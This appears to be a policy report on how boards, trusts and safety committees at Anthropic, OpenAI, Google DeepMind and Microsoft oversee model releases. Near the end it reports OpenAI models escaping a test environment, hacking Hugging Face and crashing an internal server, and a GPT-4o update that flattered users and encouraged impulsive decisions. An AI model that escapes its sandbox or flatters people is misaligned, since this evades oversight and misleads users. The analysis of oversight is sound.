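The special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the joint company. Public investors would then decide the three seats that the trust does not fill. But the board would also split into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Even a buyer who controlled every seat would need at least two annual elections to replace a majority of a seven-member board. Anthropic has long warned about AI falling into the wrong hands, and staggered terms are an old defense against hostile takeovers.

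Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would also help its board resist a buyer. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the company's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can give weight to such doubts.

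Because the trust controls Anthropic's board, Nasdaq counts the company as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on its nominating committee, so she helps vet candidates for the board that supervises her. The trustees still have the final choice for most seats.

### The November 2023 crisis at OpenAI

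OpenAI's directors once had more formal freedom than Anthropic's trustees have ever had. Until 2025, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's for-profit business, and the directors chose their own successors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but could not vote on any of the directors.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he quit the company that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

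Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the board to bring Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. By the end of Monday, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

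Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined. Altman regained a board seat in March 2024.

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff. The employees had several reasons to revolt: many admired Altman, the board had given them almost no explanation, and the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The pressure on the board came from employees rather than from a shareholder vote or a court ruling, so a trust or a special class of stock would not have protected it.

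OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The review, which finished in March 2024, found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. It also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

Safety and trust are hard to separate in this case. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Directors cannot oversee those processes if they rely on the chief executive's account of them and doubt that it is accurate. But the review is evidence against the popular account that the board tried to stop a dangerous model and lost. We can infer little from the crisis about how employees would react if directors delayed a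 particular release and published the test results that worried them.

### The 2025 restructuring of OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director. An agreement with California's attorney general confirms this power and lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release.

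On paper, the OpenAI Foundation has more control over the company's board than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic's, because it doesn't share the power to appoint directors with founders or investors. In practice, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If the company's directors approved a reckless launch, most of the people with the power to replace them would be those same directors. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, reports the views of Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School. Fried argues that the Foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than they were in 2023, but doubts that they will do anything drastic soon, because Altman chose the current board.

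Two of the Foundation's directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, have no vote on the company's board. Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Christiano, a safety researcher who was one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. Both can object with some independence, but they would need to persuade colleagues who, as directors of the company, have already heard the case for launching.

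The Foundation also has a financial interest in the business it controls. Every $100 billion added to OpenAI's value makes the Foundation about $26 billion richer. It can spend that money on its charitable work, so directors could sincerely conclude that a profitable launch serves the mission. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thinks the agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

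The agreement may not last in its current form. If the structure makes it harder for OpenAI to list its shares at a good price, Fried would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement. They could refuse, so OpenAI faces a check that Anthropic does not. But the attorneys general are elected, and their successors may care less about the agreement.

### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

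Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. The structure may not explain the returns, because founders with good prospects may find it easier to insist on control. The figures also measure only shareholder returns, not whether founder control makes products safer.

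Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds about 60% of its stockholder votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. He can therefore elect or remove the whole board even if every other stockholder opposes him. Meta's independent directors can question a launch, ask for more tests and vote against it, but they keep their seats only as long as Zuckerberg wants them to.

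At Alphabet, which owns Google, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each. Neither is chief executive, so there is some separation between the person who runs the business and the people who can replace its board, though both founders are directors and own large stakes.

Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, has no comparable protection from its parent. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. A parent company usually controls the board of a subsidiary it fully owns, so any independent director who could stop a DeepMind model would have to sit on Alphabet's board, which also oversees advertising and cloud computing.

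SpaceX owns xAI and has two classes of stock, which give Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder and chief executive, a large share of the votes. xAI started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but gave up that status in 2024, while Musk controlled it, which shows that a founder with enough votes can take on a public mission and later drop it.

Founder control shields a company from impatient investors. Zuckerberg could cancel a lucrative model and remain in charge after the share price fell. But when the founder is the one in a hurry, outside investors may be the only people with a reason to object, and they lack the votes to overrule the founder.

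Anthropic combines founder control with a trust that chooses directors, so those directors could resist the founders if the trust chose them well. Meta has no one in a similar role.

### Whether independent guardians backfire

Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that guardians who can override investors may hurt both the investors and the mission. In an account of their paper, Gioino gives only three examples of for-profit companies with such guardians: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

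When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a group of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the license of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, and its market value fell by more than $20 billion within months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

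Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors did not trust Altman to run the company safely. Altman is still there, but most of the directors who tried to remove him have left, as have several safety-minded researchers. Fried concludes that the board's attempt to increase safety probably reduced it.

The evidence for financial harm at Unilever is weaker than it looks from the figures, because its shares also fell sharply in January 2022, within the same period, after news of its £50 billion bid for a health products business, which investors disliked. The claim of harm to the mission is more convincing, since the directors plainly got the opposite of what they wanted.

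Safety staff at OpenAI might have lost influence even if the board had not dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, because the company was growing fast and had a powerful investor. The directors also chose the most drastic remedy available, with little explanation and no apparent plan for keeping the staff. Their failure is good evidence against attempting a sudden dismissal in that way, but much weaker evidence against using smaller powers, such as delaying a launch or replacing one director at a time.

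Three companies are also too few to support a general rule, and the count leaves out older companies that foundations control. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for instance, has about 77% of the votes in the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk with about 28% of its shares. It has controlled a large and profitable business for decades, and in 2025 it forced out much of the board. But the Foundation loses a great deal of money if the company does badly, which makes it more like the OpenAI Foundation than like Anthropic's trustees. Its quarrel with the board was also about commercial performance, so the case shows that a foundation can keep control of a company, but not that it would give up profit for safety.

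Guardians' influence may also be hard to see when it works, because executives who expect the trust's directors to reject a risky plan may drop it before a vote. Fried accepts that guardians can steer a company this way, provided they do not go too far, but warns that needing their agreement can slow a fast-moving business. A safety chief who wants three more weeks of tests might welcome the delay.

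Sutskever and Murati each founded an AI company after leaving OpenAI, and neither adopted a guardian structure. They may have decided that guardians do not work, or they may have preferred to keep control themselves.

### Who can undo Anthropic's trust

Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's because a large enough majority of investors could terminate the trust and remove its directors, which gives trustees a reason to avoid reckless decisions. People who want the trust to resist investors view this power much less favorably. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from May 2024, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

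Morley and colleagues confirm that in the original design a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. They call this a failsafe and say that the required majority grows over time as the technology becomes more powerful, but they do not give the percentages. The charter in force in early October 2026 did not give stockholders this power, since converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's agreement. The LessWrong post therefore inferred that the power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at that point.

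The November listing seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. Class A holders can never have more than 49.9% of the general votes, so even if every public investor wanted to abolish the trust, they could not form a simple majority without the founders, let alone a supermajority. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If that is right, the *Fortune* headline about a mission that Wall Street can veto was out of date within six months.

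This makes the trust safer from investors who want faster returns, but it remains vulnerable if the founders and employees agree that the trust's directors are holding the company back. Anthropic's founders have publicly committed themselves to safety, and many of its employees joined for that reason, so they may well defend the trust. But many employees also own stock, and at OpenAI nearly all the staff backed a chief executive against the board within three days. The trust would face its hardest test if its directors wanted to stop a launch that the founders and most of the staff believed was safe.

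## Board safety committees at AI developers

Stockholders, trustees and foundations choose directors, and a board safety committee makes a few of those directors responsible for examining individual models closely before release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the best-documented example, mainly because two attorneys general made its powers a condition of the company's restructuring and its chair had to answer questions about the committee in court.

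### From advice to a veto at OpenAI

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024, as the company began training a new flagship model. Sam Altman, the chief executive, led it with three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five of the company's technical leaders were also members, including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Matt Knight, the head of security. The committee would first review the company's safety processes for 90 days and then make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024).

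The people who ran those processes were therefore helping to review them. The committee also came at an awkward time, as OpenAI had just disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI to its intended goals, and the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Bajwa and Sriram quote a financial analyst, Gil Luria, who thought the committee completed OpenAI's change into a commercial company and would help to "streamline product development".

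In September 2024 Altman left the committee. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI promised that executives would brief the committee on tests of major models. The committee could now delay a release over safety concerns "along with the full board", a phrase that left unclear whether the committee could act alone.

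When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its safety committee stayed with the nonprofit foundation instead of moving to the company. Under a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Without this power, executives could answer the committee's objections by pointing to thresholds the company wrote itself. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same conditions.

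The thresholds also leave out some risks the committee may consider. In an interview for O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025), Kolter said the committee's work includes chatbots' effects on people's mental health, along with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

On safety and security matters, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. In the earlier hypothetical, three weeks of extra tests cost a developer $6 million in profit. OpenAI's directors could not count such a loss as a reason to skip the tests. They could still argue that the company needs revenue to pursue its mission, so the rule does not exclude all financial considerations. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review by two nonprofits, objects that OpenAI has not explained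 which decisions count as matters of safety and security.

The attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to a California court. But the foundation can change the committee's authority after giving the attorney general advance notice, and the memorandum does not expressly require consent.

### Whether the committee must approve each release

Press accounts differ on the power of OpenAI's safety committee. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* says the committee has final authority over the release of new models, while Inside Philanthropy reports that it can require fixes or delays. The extent of its power determines whether a model with an unfinished review ships on launch day.

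In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) stated that its safety committee oversees major releases and can delay them. The memorandum allows the committee to halt a release but does not require its approval for every launch. Stokel-Walker reports that under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety framework, the chief executive or a designated substitute decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

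The memorandum, however, requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, consistent with the practice before the restructuring. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, so either could contain a rule requiring approval for each release. But OpenAI had described the earlier practice as reviewing major models and delaying them if necessary, and Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed the committee's existing powers. The committee therefore most likely holds a veto, with "effective" approval meaning only that the company cannot release a model over the committee's objection.

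The distinction may matter little for the biggest launches. In May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, Kolter mentioned a "final review" of models, which suggests that the committee normally examines major models before release. A veto protects less against a release that executives consider minor and never bring to the committee.

Kolter also testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, without resistance, and that its questions or requests for data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He described requesting delays, but the memorandum also lets the committee require them. Outsiders do not know how executives would respond to an order they strongly opposed.

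### Directors who serve only the foundation

OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The attorneys general accepted most of this overlap but required the safety committee's chair, Kolter, to stay off the company's board. The company's directors help oversee its finances and strategy. Kolter has no vote on that board, so he never has to judge the safety of a launch after backing the business plan that depends on it. He can still attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same regular information as its directors.

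The requirement covers only the chair. In November 2025, the other three members of the committee all sat on both boards. Paul Christiano joined the committee when he became a foundation director in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer there. If nobody has left the committee since November 2025, three of its five members are also company directors. Kolter and Christiano would then need one more vote to halt a release, assuming the committee decides by majority.

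Both attorneys general also wanted a second director to be serving only the foundation within a year. Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's version, which requires two such directors. California's version refers to a "current" foundation director, and OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to serving only the foundation. That wording suggests that someone would give up a seat on the company's board. Appointing a newcomer did not reduce the overlap between the two boards, and two other people had joined both in July.

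In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He was particularly worried that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than researchers could make it safe. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it responded well.

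Christiano wrote that joining OpenAI's board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He wanted the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI deserves some credit for appointing a director who holds these views, but by his standard the appointment is not evidence that its models are safe. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all model evaluations and any matters involving OpenAI.

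### What other developers' directors can do

Few of the committees that companies have described publicly have the authority to halt a release. The table covers only directors' powers, because executives make most release decisions.

| Company | Who on the board oversees model safety | Known power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt a release |
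| Anthropic | The full board; the company has promised a committee | An employee wrote in 2024 that the board signs off on new frontier models, but the 2026 prospectus does not clearly say so |
| Google | Alphabet's board; the company has promised a committee | No specific power made public |
| Meta | The full board; the company has promised a committee | No specific power made public |
| Microsoft | The Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Oversees policies on responsible AI; no public veto over a model |

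Companies promised these committees in the White House accord, which Microsoft did not sign. Earlier, in 2024, Alphabet's board opposed a more modest stockholder proposal to add AI oversight to its audit committee's charter, and the proposal failed.

A board can in principle overrule its chief executive on any launch, even without a safety committee. But the full board also handles matters from acquisitions to executive pay. Unless the company has a safety committee or a written rule that dangerous models must go to the board, directors may first hear about a model's problems after its release.

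### Whether a board with executives on it is independent

In 2024 Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, described the company's board as the third line in its three lines model. He wrote that the board, with support from the Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside partners, gave an independent view of key safety decisions because its members had not developed or carried out the plans. A critic replied online that the board consisted of two executives, one investor and one other person. The critic added that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had clearly been involved in the plans and that the trustees lacked expertise in AI safety.

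Someone else defended Bowman's description by noting that the trust would gain the right to choose three of five directors that November. The other two would be the chief executive and an investor's representative. They argued that such a board could reasonably count as independent even though the chief executive was not. The critic doubted that the trust would fill its seats on time and noted that it might use one to keep Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, on the board.

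Directors chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust first gained a majority on the company's board in April 2026, but held it only briefly. A board can include an executive and still be able to overrule the executives, as long as the outside directors have enough votes to win without them and a chance to talk after they leave. Directors may need executives in the room to explain what a test result means. Nasdaq requires the independent directors of listed companies to meet regularly on their own, so Anthropic's independent directors now have a chance to talk without executives present.

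Bowman's account would have another weakness even if every director were an outsider. The third line is supposed to stay out of management's decisions, but a board that signs off on a model takes part in one of those decisions. Someone else therefore has to check whether the board relied on good evidence.

OpenAI took its chief executive, Sam Altman, off the safety committee, but he remains on the foundation's board, which controls the committee. The memorandum also lets the company's board judge which of its directors are independent. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, but Not For Private Gain argues that most of the others have business ties that could affect their judgment. Two of them run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Such directors may want a new model early for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's share price.

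At Meta and Alphabet, even a committee of outsiders would depend on founders who control enough votes to replace its members. Microsoft has no controlling stockholder, so its directors' positions are more secure. But its chief executive, Satya Nadella, became chair of the board in 2021, which gave him considerable influence over what the directors discuss.

### Expertise, information and staff

OpenAI's first committee had considerable technical knowledge because it included the people who built the company's models and safeguards. When the committee became independent, it relied much more on Kolter for this. His research includes automated methods for testing whether models are robust, according to OpenAI (2024). Nakasone brought experience in cybersecurity. Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, can also judge whether a model that behaves well in tests is likely to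 behave well elsewhere.

At Anthropic, the director best known for technical work on AI is Dario Amodei, who as chief executive would be defending the launch. Alphabet made the computer scientist John Hennessy its chair in 2018, but a computer scientist doesn't necessarily know how to test a frontier model. Meta and Microsoft have had many technology executives and investors on their boards, but neither is known for having a director who specializes in AI safety. These companies could hire outside experts to advise a committee, but its members would need to know enough to ask them useful questions.

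Even an expert committee relies on executives for information. OpenAI's committee receives briefings before major launches and reports on how models behave after release, and the company promised in 2024 that members would regularly meet its safety and security teams. Anthropic's trustees may not see everything they ask for. The anonymous staff reports required by California's SB 53 give directors another source. Google, Meta and Microsoft have disclosed little about what their directors see before a particular launch.

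A briefing before release can also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". After AI agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

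It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these warnings before the attack. The company later said the committee would oversee its investigation. The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, so it could have asked questions about the tests, but only if someone had told it what was happening. A rule listing which incidents must be reported to the committee, and how quickly, would be more useful here than a stronger veto over releases.

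The committee's members are part-time directors, so they need people who can follow up on what they hear. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the staff, models and other resources that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides if they disagree. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

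Employees on loan from the company could rerun tests for the committee, but they would be questioning the work of executives who influence their careers. The committee would do better with a few analysts of its own, whom executives could not dismiss, and a budget for outside testers. American law requires listed companies, including Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, to let their audit committees hire their own advisers and to pay for them, but it does not require this for a committee that oversees only AI safety.

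### Records of decisions

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. His testimony six months later disclosed how many times the committee had formally requested a delay, but OpenAI has not explained when the committee made those requests or why. In September 2026 OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes that decision to the company, so it is not a known use of the committee's veto.

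A useful record would include the tests the committee saw, what it asked for, how each member voted and what the company changed. Parts of it may need to stay private because a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, but a committee could publish a short summary after the company had fixed the problem. Meta's Oversight Board is an existing example of this kind of public reporting. It publishes reasoned rulings on some of the company's decisions about users' posts. *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* notes that none of the Oversight Board's members are Meta directors. Neither Meta nor the other four developers publish comparable rulings on the release of AI models.

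Without such summaries, the two formal requests in Kolter's testimony are hard to interpret. Executives may have brought the committee well-tested models that needed few delays, or the members may have been too willing to accept what they heard.

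## How a release decision moves from test results to the chief executive

By the time a board committee hears about a model, staff have usually tested it, written up the results and advised the executives who decide whether to release it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about these steps for readers to follow a model through them, while Google and Microsoft have published less.

### OpenAI's procedure

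OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework sets two thresholds for each danger. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice create a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

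Before release, staff run automated tests on each model the framework covers and compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower tests, such as laboratory studies. If a model reaches the High threshold, staff write a second report on its safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions, but it should try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

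The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group only advises, and under the framework it cannot "filibuster", because the chief executive can decide without it. The chief executive also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and can decline to reappoint a member who keeps recommending delays. The board can reverse a decision, and its safety committee can halt a release.

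Employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, so a chief executive who ignored it would risk colleagues finding out. The public gets less information, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a release but not whether the group agreed.

Outsiders do some of the testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced in November 2026, in which four organizations, including Apollo Research and METR, evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company.

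California's SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. This document covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI may not release the model without further safeguards. But the document does not name the person who judges what is acceptable, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail.

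### Anthropic's procedure

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, the company's experts draft a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report then goes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. Both must find the assessment adequate and approve any release or training that depends on it.

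Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about individual models, reviews major contracts and interprets the company's Responsible Scaling Policy in doubtful cases. This approval power is in effect a veto, which no member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has. But the policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer, who can dismiss them, or what happens if they and the chief executive disagree. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to sideline than an ordinary employee, but also owns a large stake in the company, and a chief science officer helps create the models that the officer has to judge.

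Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. This is a weaker role than the sign-off on new models that Sam Bowman described in 2024. The one exception is when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, in which case the board and the trust must both approve the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so presumably also judges when this exception applies.

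If Anthropic releases a model between two Risk Reports, and the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis at release. Outside reviewers, when Anthropic uses them, receive a Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Their criticism will therefore usually arrive after the executives have decided, although Anthropic says it may later require reviewers to finish before the board's review.

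### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Until 2026, Anthropic had a commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. If a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could provide immediately, the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required Anthropic to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this with a much narrower promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to doing the second alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

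Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could largely automate AI research:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

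The first promise can expire before Anthropic finishes its safety case. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and needs seven months to make the case. The promise would lapse with at least three months of work left, after about four months or sooner if Anthropic stopped regarding its lead as significant. The second promise depends on evidence about rivals that Anthropic admits it will often lack.

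In April 2026, version 3.1 added a sentence saying that Anthropic might also pause in other circumstances. Anthropic (2026) called this a clarification, which is accurate because a company is always free to pause. The February rewrite had removed a rule that a technical leader could cite when a commercial leader wanted to go ahead. The change log for the next three versions, up to July, lists nothing that restores that rule. Since April, however, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

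OpenAI has a similar escape clause. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, as long as it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Anthropic's version is better in one respect, because it requires the board and trust to approve a decision based on this kind of argument, and OpenAI's framework does not.

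The company with the looser written promise is sometimes the one that pauses. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause.

### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework named three councils that might approve the company's plan for a model that reached a warning threshold. It listed them as examples and did not specify which of them had to approve a given model. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who leads the company's responsibility work, have co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the lab's chief AGI scientist, has led the AGI Safety Council. The third, the Trust and Compliance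 Council, belongs to Google as a whole.

Google also has a group outside the development team that runs its own tests before release. This group gives the developers only its broad findings, which makes it harder for them to train a model to pass the tests. But even a good test does not determine who acts on the result, and Google has not said publicly whether a chief executive can overrule the councils.

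Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint review panel, called the Deployment Safety Board, for OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI said in 2023 that this panel had to approve either company's decision to deploy a model above a certain capability level, such as GPT-4. Under Microsoft's own 2025 framework, the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision after receiving a written case that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

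| Company | Who tests and writes the assessment | Who advises | Who decides | Who can block or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company staff, with some outside testers | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The board; its safety committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Company experts | Other staff and usually outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board has general authority over executives; it and the trust must approve some Risk Reports |
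| Google DeepMind | Developers and a separate testing group | Safety specialists | Review councils approve plans for dangerous capabilities; the final decider on a release is not public | No specific power made public |
| Microsoft | Company staff | Staff who write the recommendation | Executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates | The joint Deployment Safety Board, for OpenAI's most capable models |

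### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft may have tested GPT-4 without the joint board's approval. In late 2022, months before GPT-4's public release, Microsoft was testing a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed the tests included GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval.

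Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. According to later reports, the company then acknowledged that small tests had used an early version of GPT-4 that the board had not reviewed in advance. The remaining dispute is mainly about how serious this was. Microsoft could regard a small test as a normal step before a launch, but the model's users in India were members of the public.

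OpenAI's directors apparently did not know about the missing approval. In 2025 Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that an employee had stopped one of them after a six-hour board meeting to ask about it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who knew the business far better than the outside directors, had not mentioned it in the meeting.

The joint board had a formal veto, but it was useless if engineers could release the model to users without asking. A system that blocked any release until someone recorded an approval would have been more reliable than a rule. The two companies would also have had to decide in advance whether a small test counted as a release.

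### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later and published an unusually frank explanation on May 2.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery, so the testers had no score to support their concern. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reaction, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

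The trial with users was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them. Asking other users whether they liked the result would mostly confirm that the training had worked. The expert testers were instead judging whether the answers were good for the person receiving them.

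The Safety Advisory Group was probably not involved. OpenAI had published the current Preparedness Framework ten days earlier, and it covers small updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. Its list of tracked dangers does not include flattery, and the new version had just dropped persuasion. A model that flatters its users can therefore reach hundreds of millions of people without going through the company's most formal safety procedure.

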